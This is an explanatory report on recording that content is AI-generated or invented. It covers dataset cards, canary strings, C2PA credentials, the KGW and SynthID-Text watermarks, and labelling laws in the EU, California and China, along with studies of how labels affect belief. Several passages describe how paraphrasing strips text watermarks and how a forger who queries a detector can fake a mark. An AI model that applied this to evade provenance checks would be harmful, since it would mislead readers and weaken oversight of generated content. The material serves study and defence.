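The developer of a risk calculator would know that the patients in its training data were invented if whoever generated them had recorded this and the record had stayed with the data. Several techniques can attach such a record to a text, an image or a dataset. Some of these records survive copying much better than others, and most contain slightly different information from what a reader needs.

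### Generated, invented and false

A record might carry three separate facts: that a model made the content, that the content is invented, and that it is false. Who wrote a text has no fixed connection with whether it is invented, so all four combinations occur:

| | Factual | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | A nurse's note about a real patient | Murdoch's lieutenant; the April Fool's joke about bees |
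| Generated by a model | A rephrased web page; an AI-drafted note about a real visit | Danielle Everett's note |

Any of the four boxes can contain falsehoods. A nurse may write down the wrong dose, and a program that drafts notes may transcribe one incorrectly. An invented claim can also be true by chance, as when a made-up poll matches the result.

Most marking schemes record only whether a text was generated, not whether it was invented. If a hospital used AI to draft notes after real visits, those notes would carry the same mark as Everett's invented ones, although a doctor should rely on the hospital's notes and not on hers. Whether a text was invented matters more to the reader, but often only the person who asked for the text knows, so a company can't add this information automatically to everything its model writes. Hardly any scheme records whether a text is false, because somebody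 would have to check every claim.

### Dataset cards and flags on each record

A dataset card is a page that describes a dataset. On Hugging Face, it is a text file stored with the data. It starts with machine-readable fields, such as the language and licence, followed by prose. The idea owes much to *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that datasets come with documentation like that of electronic components. The proposal lists questions about why someone made the dataset, what is in it and how they collected it.

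A good dataset card for synthetic patients would name the model, give the prompts and state that none of the patients exists. But people can easily copy the data without the card, and the card includes only what its authors choose to disclose, as the stroke dataset with a "confidential source" shows. Hohensinner and colleagues describe provenance graphs for data that goes through many stages. These graphs record each processing step as well as the original source.

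A per-record flag marks every generated row as synthetic. The script that generates a patient also fills in a column, perhaps called "synthetic", and anyone who later mixes the file with real records can filter on it. If Everett's record had included this column, it would still have been clearly marked as synthetic after the export step removed the two "sampler" fields. Someone who copied only the text of her note would still lose the flag, so a careful designer would repeat it in the note's last line.

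This raises again the objection from HL7's discussion that marking a record may undermine the test it was made for. One solution is to keep the flag in the stored file and remove it only from the temporary copy given to the system under test. The original is then safe to share, and testers can delete the copy after the test.

### Canary strings

People who write tests for language models don't want the answers to end up in training data, because a model that has seen them will score too well. So they add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests published in 2022, includes one in its files, next to a sentence asking developers not to train on the material.

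The makers generate the code and paste it into every file. Developers then search the pages they have crawled and discard any that contain it. Anyone can later give a trained model the first half of the code and ask for the rest. Guessing dozens of random characters is practically impossible, so a correct answer shows that the model trained on some page containing the code, though that page may only have discussed it.

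Canary strings work only if developers look for them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by accident.

The same method would suit generated fiction. In *Believe It or Not*, notices did little to stop models from absorbing plausible falsehoods, but a canary string lets developers keep the whole document out of training data. It would be most useful if makers of invented records agreed on one string, so that developers didn't have to look for a different one for every dataset. It would not prevent retrieval unless search tools also checked for it.

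### Signed credentials, and why plain text loses them

C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from. It takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. For a generated image, it works like this:

1. The program that makes the image writes a short statement, called a manifest, about which tool made it.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, which is a code that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds it to the manifest.
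3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and stores it in the file's metadata.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature.

If both checks succeed, the reader knows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the picture is truthful, because a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude attaches such credentials to the image files it produces. The credentials show that Claude made or processed the file and contain nothing that identifies the user.

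Plain text has no metadata. Copying a paragraph transfers the characters and perhaps some formatting, but nothing else from the file. If someone pasted Everett's note from a signed file into an email, the pasted copy would not include the file's credentials.

Images can also lose the record that they were generated, for example when someone takes a screenshot. OpenAI therefore gives its images both C2PA metadata, which can hold more information, and an invisible watermark, which is more likely to remain when the image moves between sites. Users can also ask for a visible watermark, but OpenAI does not count that as a machine-readable signal.

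### The green-list watermark

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. Most later research builds on a method from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Researchers often call it KGW, after its first three authors. It adds a few steps each time the model produces a token:

1. A program converts the preceding token into a number, using a secret key.
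2. That number determines a random-looking division of the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is γ (gamma), often one half.
3. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It picks the next token from the adjusted scores, then repeats the process with new lists.

The bonus makes a green word more likely when many words would fit, but it has almost no effect on the choice of word or the quality of the text when only one would fit, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

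To detect the mark, a program with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. If G of the T tokens are green, the test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. An unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 should have about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. With 140 green tokens, z is about 5.7, and fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high. If a paraphrase reduces the count to 112, z falls to about 1.7. Roughly one in 22 unmarked texts would reach that score, so it is useless as evidence that the text was marked.

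Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with z above 4, which here means at least 129 green tokens. In theory, this threshold wrongly flags three human texts in 100,000. In their experiment, it caught 98.4% of marked 200-token texts. Most of the texts it missed were passages where the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

The method resists light editing. If every token in a 1,000-token text is green and an attacker who knows the key replaces 200 of them, each replacement can make at most two tokens non-green, because each token's list depends on the token before it. At least 600 green tokens remain, which gives a z-score of about 6.3 or higher. But a paraphrase can change most of the words at once.

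### From green lists to SynthID-Text

Favouring green words can make a model perform worse. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a small model solved 81.1% of school mathematics problems without a watermark and 75.6% with a version of KGW.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), is the best-known alternative. It replaces the bonus with a tournament. The program draws several candidate tokens according to the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them off. It scores each candidate using a secret key and the last few tokens, keeps the higher scorer in each pair, and repeats this until one token is left to add to the text. A detector with the key then checks whether the tokens in a passage have unusually high scores. Because every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities, the watermark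 never adds a word that the model would not have used.

Google tested the method on part of the traffic to its chatbot, Gemini. Anthropic reports that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Anthropic introduced its own watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, to comply with EU law. According to Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*, the watermark covers all text from supported models, including text obtained through the company's API. Synthetic datasets generated with those models should therefore carry it. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI also plans to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU.

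A SynthID-Text mark records only that a text was generated, not whether its content was invented. Anthropic acknowledges that its detector can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. The mark is also weak in short or factual passages, where the model has fewer choices of wording. A model has more choices when it invents, so a generated story should carry a stronger mark than a list of facts of the same length. Everett's name would carry no mark, because it came from Faker rather than the model.

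### What remains after a paraphrase

Researchers have tried to make text watermarks withstand rewriting. *PASA* (2026) bases the mark on the meaning of a passage instead of its exact tokens, and *AliMark* (2026) marks whole sentences. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) is for models that send each token through only some of their internal parts, and it puts the mark in positions that depend on which parts the token goes through. *OpenMarkX* (2025) is for models that anyone can download.

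| Study | Watermark | Change to the text | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | VOW, a green-list method | None | 99.4% |
| Luan and colleagues | VOW | Paraphrase by a language model | Under 10% |
| *PASA* | PASA | Some words replaced | 93.0% |
| *PASA* | KGW | Some words replaced | 73.5% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Its own, on two models | One paraphrase | 34.9% and 57.0% |
| *OpenMarkX* | Two methods | One paraphrase | 25% and 32% |
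| *OpenMarkX* | Two methods | Three paraphrases in a row | 12% and 17% |

All the figures for altered text are based on a lenient limit of roughly one false alarm per hundred unmarked texts. The result for unaltered text is based on a far stricter target of one in 100,000. The newer methods still work fairly well when words are replaced, but a full paraphrase removes the mark from many or most texts.

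In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) asked whether a watermark would be good enough evidence for an American court. They used a small language model to paraphrase texts marked with KGW, a related method called Unigram, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. Paraphrasing removed every KGW and Unigram mark that was detectable beforehand, and 58 of 59 SynthID marks. A defence lawyer could therefore produce a version of the text with the same meaning and no watermark.

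Their detectors also missed between 70% and 83% of marked texts that nobody had altered, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.4% in *VOW*. They tested only 30 unaltered texts per method, and one small model wrote those for KGW and Unigram. The gap suggests that detection depends heavily on the model and the settings, so neither result reliably predicts how well detection would work on a commercial chatbot's text. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger comparison from 2025, WaterPark, where detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. After a single rewrite by ChatGPT, detection fell below 30% for all ten methods.

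### Checking a watermark from outside

A text watermark is useful only to people who can check it, which normally requires the company's key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, examined whether someone without the key could even confirm that Claude has a watermark.

In the published test for a watermark, a model copies some digits and then chooses one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If the watermark's choices depend on the preceding tokens, the model should tend to choose the same word whenever it copies the same digits. Ten versions of the test detected no watermark in Claude Fable's output, although Anthropic had stated that the model was watermarked.

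Experiments on an open model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked when the sequence of tokens just before it has already appeared in the text. If the software counts the prompt as part of the text, copying digits from the prompt turns off the mark where the test looks for it. It isn't clear that Claude's software does this.

A redesigned test found the expected kind of pattern on Fable and not on two other Claude models, which were unmarked at the time. But the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than others. An open model with no watermark also showed a pattern about as strong. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic listed the two comparison models as marked and one of them developed the same pattern. Outsiders still have to rely largely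 on what a company tells them.

Luan and colleagues designed VOW to reduce that dependence. The company publishes a signed description of its detector. An organisation can then have a text checked without revealing it to the company, and can prove the result to others. Their paper also describes how a forger who can learn from the detector whether each token is green can fake a mark by keeping the green tokens and replacing the rest. All 1,000 texts they built this way against VOW passed as marked, although the model that wrote them had no access to the key. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence when strangers can get such detailed answers from the detector.

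### Names and numbers reserved for invention

Reserved identifiers come closer to recording within the text that something is invented. Besides example.com, the organisations that manage internet addresses have set aside every address ending in .test or .invalid. They also reserve three blocks of numerical network addresses for documentation, beginning with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113. For television and radio drama, the British regulator Ofcom reserves telephone numbers such as 020 7946 0000 to 0999 in London, which serve the same purpose as the American 555 numbers.

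Reserved phone numbers and domains keep someone who acts on a fiction from reaching a stranger. A viewer who rings a reserved number from a drama disturbs nobody. In the security exercise whose fictional target shared a domain with a real company, the AI models would have stayed away from that company if the target's address had ended in .test.

Reserved identifiers may survive rewriting better than a watermark, because a paraphrase usually keeps telephone numbers and web addresses. A developer could also search training data for them and inspect the pages that contain them. But they don't stop people from believing a story, since few readers know that 192.0.2.1 belongs to nobody. They also don't prove that the rest of a document is invented, because accurate software manuals often use example.com.

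Nobody can reserve personal names the way internet addresses are reserved, because no organisation controls who receives a name. Parents can call a child almost anything and adults can change their names, so a name that nobody has today may belong to someone later. A short list of approved fictional names would also be useless for testing hospital software, which has to cope with the variety of real names. Even John Doe is unsuitable, because American hospitals and courts use it for real people whose identity is unknown or secret.

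By default, Synthea adds digits to its patients' names, which makes the names look plainly artificial. This is only a partial solution, because it stops working if someone deletes the digits to make the records look better.

### A dataset of invented fallacies

A release can document its data carefully and still leave a later user unsure what to believe. In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) wanted to train models to recognise bad arguments about health research but had few real examples. A program took claims that misrepresented a scientific paper and retrieved passages from that paper, which a language model then used to invent more bad arguments. The released version contains 901 of these invented arguments, all generated by GPT-5.

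After training on the data, the model LLaMA 2 13B scored 0.68 out of 1 at classifying fallacies, up from 0.22.

Poliakov and Shvai name the generating model, print the prompts and give the number of examples of each fallacy. From these counts, a user can see that the dataset does not reflect how often people make each mistake. For instance, arguments that ignore relevant evidence make up 7% of the generated set but 28% of the real test examples. Poliakov and Shvai also warn that no medical expert reviewed the material and that someone could use it to spread health misinformation.

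Without that review, readers can't tell from the release which statements are false. The prompt specified three fields per example: a context from the paper, a fallacy and its class. The context may be an accurate summary or a subtly wrong one. A bad argument can contain true statements, so the fallacy's class doesn't show whether a particular sentence is false. One separately generated claim, that long-term protection against COVID-19 depends on durable immune memory, sounds reasonable.

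The prompt also doesn't specify a field that identifies each example as synthetic. Each fallacy's class is enough warning as long as the two stay together. If someone copied only the fallacies, readers would get hundreds of persuasive bad arguments based on real research, with nothing in the requested text to mark them as exercises. Adding fields for the generating model and for whether an expert had checked the facts would help.

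### Looking for generated text in training data

When a collection of text has no marks or documentation, its users can only look for statistical signs of generation. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole collection at a time, so that errors about individual documents tend to cancel out. They use three measures:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly rare sequences of words die out
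- how far three small language models disagree about the predictability of each document, since they tend to disagree less about generated text

The program compares the results with those for text written before language models were common. The score is the distance between the two sets of results, adjusted for how the measures normally vary together.

Repetitive human writing can look generated. With a simple threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the program wrongly flagged 21% of clean samples in legal, clinical and encyclopedic styles. Setting the threshold on a separate sample reduced this to about 4%, though most of those test texts came from templates.

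The evidence for the method as a whole is thin. Its main test used eight clean sentences and six repetitive templates, and vocabulary alone tracked the amount of contamination slightly better than the combined score did. Another experiment showed that excessive filtering can remove useful documents. When Myakala and colleagues removed three quarters of a small collection, more than the contaminated share, they lost two or three of the eight documents with facts they wanted the model to learn.

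Even a perfect filter of this kind would detect only whether a text was generated, not whether its contents were invented. It would discard an accurate rephrased page, like those DatologyAI generates for training, and keep a hoax written by a person. Developers who want some synthetic text but no invented patients need records from the people who made the text.

### Would marking everything stop leaks?

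If every company marked everything its models wrote, readers and developers could in principle check a doubtful text before relying on it. This would help most when misinformation spreads by accident, because nobody is trying to remove the mark. For example, a student who cut the heading off a teacher's invented hospital story would leave the watermark in place. A news site that checked the story would learn that a model had probably written it and would have good reason to call the hospital.

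A watermark in generated text might not last long. A chatbot that retrieves a generated story normally rewords it, which removes the original watermark. The chatbot may add a new one, but that would show only that a model wrote the answer, which the user already knows. Developers who rephrase web pages for training data would also remove watermarks unintentionally, and anyone who wants to deceive people can paraphrase the text on purpose.

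Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are even harder to cover. Software usually adds the watermark while it picks each token, and whoever runs the model can leave that step out. Some methods address this problem, but one of them, *OpenMarkX*, has weak results after the text is paraphrased. A rule that binds the large chatbot companies would also not affect copies of open models already in circulation.

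A system for marking generated text would not mark hoaxes written by people. On True Crime Case Files, even a perfect system would have identified only the scripts that ChatGPT wrote, although every murder was invented. It might even have made the creator's own scripts more convincing, if viewers had learned to treat unmarked text as reliable.

Detectors also make mistakes, which matter most when few of the texts are generated. Suppose a publisher checks a million articles, of which 10,000 are generated and paraphrased. At the better rates in *WoE Wrote It?*, the detector would catch 5,700 of them. If it also flagged 1.1% of the rest, it would wrongly flag about 10,900 human-written articles, nearly two thirds of all those it flagged. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag far fewer articles but miss more of the generated ones.

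Such a system would not have caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had no text watermark in July 2026 and a message of a few sentences would probably have been too short for a detector anyway. Even if a detective had found a mark, they would not have known whether the witness was invented, because a real witness might also have used a chatbot to write the message.

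## What labelling laws require and what labels do

Watermarks don't help a reader who has no detector. A disclosure label is a visible or audible notice that AI generated or altered the content. China, the European Union and California now have laws that require labels, hidden marks or both. These laws mostly concern how content was made rather than whether it is invented, so they fit generated fiction imperfectly.

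### Who must label what

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use those systems professionally. Providers must put machine-readable marks, such as watermarks, in what their systems generate. Deployers must clearly label deepfakes, which are generated or altered images, recordings or videos that resemble existing people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also clearly label generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

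These duties began on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market, but it did not postpone deployers' duty to label content for readers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), deployers need not retroactively label deepfakes made before August, but they must label text generated before then if they publish it now.

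The guidelines don't bind the courts. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July and left formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply, and Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the code has passed its formal assessment. Under the code, a visible label shows the letters "AI" in capitals and can go near the headline of a text. On a video it appears at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people join late or share clips. In user tests in several EU countries, icons were clearer when they included a word such as "modified".

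California's AI Transparency Act is aimed mainly at companies that build generators. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, these companies must embed a hidden record in generated images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time, and must offer a tool that reads it. The duties that began in August did not cover text, so they would not have affected a generated news article.

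An amendment in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) moved the act's start date from January to August 2026. Another amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. The act had applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users and now applies to any generative system open to the public in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The version of SB 1000 before lawmakers in August would also have dropped a duty to offer users an optional visible label. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a new rule against deleting digital watermarks.

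China has the broadest labelling rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025. AI services must put visible labels on generated text, images, audio and video that could confuse the public, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. People who post generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for hidden labels and mark posts as generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated, depending on the evidence. A service may omit the visible label if the user asks and accepts the duty to label the content, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

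| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Start date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, marking | Providers | Put machine-readable marks in all generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, labelling | Deployers | Label deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 | Same as for marking |
| California, generators | Companies that build them | Embed a hidden record and offer a tool to read it | 2 August 2026; smaller systems since 30 September 2026 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
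| California, later phases | Large platforms and sites that host AI systems; then makers of cameras and recorders | Further duties on provenance | 1 January 2027; 1 January 2028 | Same as for generators |
| China | AI services, platforms and people who post | Add, check for or declare labels | 1 September 2025 | Set by other laws |

The EU limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms.

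### The EU's lighter rule for evident fiction

The AI Act has a lighter rule for deepfakes in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The deployer must still disclose them, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the code, a film can carry the notice in its credits, and a gallery can print it on a leaflet or an entrance ticket. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the code gives no detailed guidance on how this should look in practice.

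Some generated fiction needs no label. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because nobody would take it for a real event. A cinema film with an actor digitally made to look younger falls under the lighter rule. A realistic video needs an ordinary label if its audience could be unsure what it is, even if its maker considers it art.

The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly. It says deployers should consider the style of the work, where it appears and what its audience expects, including any children and older people likely to see it. They should treat a work that both informs and entertains as informative. A video can count as a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

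Under the guidelines, "existing" people and events include those that could plausibly exist. If the creator of True Crime Case Files posted his video about the Littleton murder today, with generated pictures of the husband and stepson, the pictures could still count as resembling "existing" people even though both men were invented. This stretches the word, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually reject this reading. But a narrower one would exempt nearly all realistic fiction about invented people, however many viewers it fooled.

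His defence that "true crime" is only a genre would probably fail too, because the lighter rule excludes works whose nature could be unclear to their audience. He earned his living from the channel, so he could not rely on the exemption for personal use. Living in the United States would not help either if he expected people in the EU to watch.

He would therefore have to label the video clearly at the start, but the label would describe only the pictures. Real documentaries also use generated reconstructions, so a viewer could accept that the pictures were AI-generated and still believe that someone had died in Littleton.

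### The hospital story under the text rule

Deployers must label generated text published to inform the public on matters such as politics or health. They are exempt if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content. The lighter rule for fiction doesn't apply to text, but generated fantasy novels need no label because they aren't published to inform the public.

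The Commission says the review must include fact-checking and that correcting the spelling is not enough. The publisher should make contact details for the responsible person or company easy to find. If AI changes the substance of the text after an editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies.

The teacher's story about a hospital that hid infections shows how these rules work in practice.

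| What happens to the story | Is a label required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher gives it to her class | No | A class is a closed group, not the public |
| A student posts it as a joke | Probably not | The student acts privately and didn't generate it |
| A news site copies the student's post | Probably not | The site didn't use AI to produce it |
| A news site generates such a story and posts it unread | Yes | It concerns public health and nobody reviewed it |
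| A news site generates such a story, checks it and takes responsibility | No | The editorial exemption applies |
| A news site adds a realistic generated photograph of the hospital | Yes, for the photograph | It is a deepfake |
| A chatbot summarises the story for one patient | No | Only one person can read the answer |

The news site that copied the student's post deserved most of the blame for the patient's delay, yet the EU's labelling rule would probably not apply to it, because platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's generated content are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve labels, but the student had already removed the teacher's heading. The chatbot's company would have to tell the patient that she was dealing with an AI system, but she presumably knew that already.

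The editorial exemption could seem to cover a publisher who intends a hoax. On a literal reading, an editor who checks the story, learns that the hospital doesn't exist and publishes anyway has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. A better reading is that approving a known falsehood is not editorial control, since the guidelines expect the editor to check facts and sources. The hoaxer might also claim that the rule doesn't apply because the text was meant to mislead the public rather than inform it. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because accepting it would exempt the most harmful texts.

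The exemption makes sense for honest publishers because it rewards the checking that would have protected the patient. But checking doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Steven Rosenbaum's heavily edited book showed.

### Whether labels change belief and sharing

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) tested how 7,579 Americans responded to labels on social media posts. Some labels described how the content was made, and others warned that it could mislead. On average, the labels reduced people's belief in the posts and their willingness to engage with them.

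*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage and colleagues, 2025) found less effect on sharing. The study assigned 911 people to one of ten label designs or to no label. The labels made people more likely to think the content came from AI, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. With only about 80 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Both experiments asked people what they would do, which is an imperfect guide to what they actually share.

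In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on headlines with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. They used true and false headlines, some written by people and the rest by AI. When a headline was labelled "AI-generated", people rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false".

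These experiments suggest that a label has a modest effect on whether people believe a short post. A headline gives readers little else to judge by, so a note about its origin can have some influence.

### Whether labels reduce persuasion

A longer text gives readers reasons to agree with it, and those reasons may persuade them regardless of who wrote it. To test this, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). One group was told that an expert AI model had written the argument, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label.

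The arguments changed people's support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

This seems to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's results, but the tasks were different. Readers can judge an argument about student athletes on its merits, whereas they have to trust a report of an event if they don't know whether it happened. The phrase "expert AI model" may also have sounded more reliable than "AI-generated". It isn't obviously wrong for readers to still find a good argument persuasive after learning that a machine wrote it.

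Being influenced by a fabricated confession is harder to defend. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky report three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to admit to a crime or a moral offence. Some were first warned that the video was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

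Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information goes on affecting people's judgements after they accept that it is false. The effect may have been stronger in these experiments because participants had never heard of the person in the video and had little else to base a judgement on. Viewers' existing knowledge of a well-known politician would give the politician some protection against a deepfake, but a private person would not have that protection, and many people who saw the video might never learn anything else about them.

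### Whether labels make people doubt true content

Altay and Gilardi found that labelling headlines "AI-generated" made people less likely to believe them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Participants doubted the labelled headlines largely because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story without human supervision, not because they took "AI-generated" to mean "false". Those doubts would be mistaken if a newspaper had used AI only to shorten a headline that a reporter had written and checked.

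Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found a similar drawback for publishers in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2025), an experiment with 1,483 Americans. Readers trusted a news organisation less when its articles were labelled as AI-generated, although they did not rate the articles themselves as less accurate or fair. Listing each article's sources largely removed the loss of trust. This suggests that readers want to know what the claims are based on, which an AI label doesn't show.

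General warnings can also do harm. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them doubt real political videos but didn't make them better at identifying fake ones. A politician filmed doing something wrong could benefit from this doubt.

Some loss of belief in true content would be acceptable if labels greatly reduced belief in false content. But a label that lowers belief in both by about the same amount makes people more sceptical without helping them tell true from false. A disclosure label may still be worthwhile because people want to know how something was made, but it shouldn't be presented as a cure for misinformation unless it makes people better at judging what is true.

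### Why a known fiction can still mislead

Labels also work less well than one might expect, even when everyone understands them. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger gave students short stories in which characters made claims about the world, some correct and some wrong. For instance, a character might name the wrong city as a country's capital. The students later took a general knowledge test.

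Students who had read a wrong fact in a story were more likely to give it as their answer, even though they knew they had been reading fiction. Correct facts in the stories also improved their answers. Many students believed they had known the facts, including the wrong ones, before the experiment.

This probably happens because people often remember a claim after forgetting where they read it, and because an answer that comes to mind easily feels like something they have long known. Learning from stories is also usually sensible, because novelists get most background facts right.

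In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio found that warning students that stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. Using easier stories, which were meant to leave readers more attention for checking, didn't help either. The only thing that helped was having students press a key whenever they noticed an error, which reduced the number of errors they learned from the stories but didn't eliminate them. It seems that readers can check fiction as they read, but only do so when something keeps reminding them.

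A disclosure label at the top of a story is like the warning that failed. Language models trained on invented documents have a similar weakness, though for different reasons.

These experiments concern background facts, and nobody finished the stories believing that the characters were real. A student who reads Danielle Everett's note in NVIDIA's tutorial will likewise know that she doesn't exist, but if the model had given her the wrong dose of a real medicine, the student might remember the dose and forget where it came from. Saying that the patient is invented doesn't prevent this, so anyone who teaches with invented records also needs to check the medical facts in them.

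Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007) that a story changed readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after they read it. This is probably because readers forget that an idea came from fiction sooner than they forget the idea itself. An experiment that tests a label within minutes may therefore overstate how long the label protects readers.

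### What people conclude when there is no label

Labelling some content may lead people to draw conclusions about content without a label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the remaining false headlines seem more accurate. Their first experiment measured belief among 5,271 participants, and their second measured willingness to share among 1,568.

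In the second experiment, people who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines would consider sharing 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without one. Apparently, some people assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing mark no longer suggested that a headline was true.

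Those warnings came from fact-checkers, so the experiment doesn't show that AI labels have the same effect. But readers could easily make a similar inference and assume that an unlabelled post is human-made or genuine. How often they would be wrong depends on how many generated posts go unlabelled.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 posts are generated and half of those have labels. That leaves 80 unlabelled posts, of which 20 are generated, so 25% of the unlabelled posts still come from AI. In general, if *g* is the generated share of all posts and *c* is the share of generated posts with labels, then:

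generated share of unlabelled posts = *g*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *gc*)

| Generated posts with a label | Generated share of unlabelled posts |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 90% | 6% |

The absence of a label therefore makes it less likely that AI wrote the post, but a 25% chance is still too high for a reader to treat as nearly zero.

Thinking that an unlabelled post is less likely to be deceptive is a worse mistake. Suppose that five of the 100 posts are generated fabrications by people who want to deceive and who don't label them. Fabrications made up 5% of what readers saw before labelling. Afterwards, they make up five of the 80 unlabelled posts, or 6.25%, because only honest people have labelled their posts. Under these assumptions, readers should trust unlabelled posts slightly less than before, although the implied truth effect would lead them to trust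 those posts more.

### "AI-generated", "fictional" and "false"

The wording of a label affects whether people take it to mean that content was made with AI or that it could mislead them. *What Label Should Be Applied to Content Produced by Generative AI?* (Epstein and colleagues, 2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which content various terms should apply to. Participants associated "AI generated" with anything AI had made, whether or not it was misleading, and associated "manipulated" and "deepfake" more closely with content that could mislead. "AI generated" is therefore a good term for disclosing AI's role but a poor one for warning people about deception.

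| Label | What a reader learns | What remains unknown | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | A model made the content | Whether it is invented, true or checked | The AI company or the user |
| Fictional | Someone invented the people or events | Whether the background facts are right | Whoever asked for or wrote the fiction |
| False | Someone has checked a claim and rejected it | Who made the claim and why | A fact-checker or an informed editor |

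The label "false" has the largest effect on belief. In *Fact-Checker Warning Labels Are Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-Checkers* (2024), Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. But "false" is an odd description of a novel or an invented patient, because it would suggest that someone had made a mistake.

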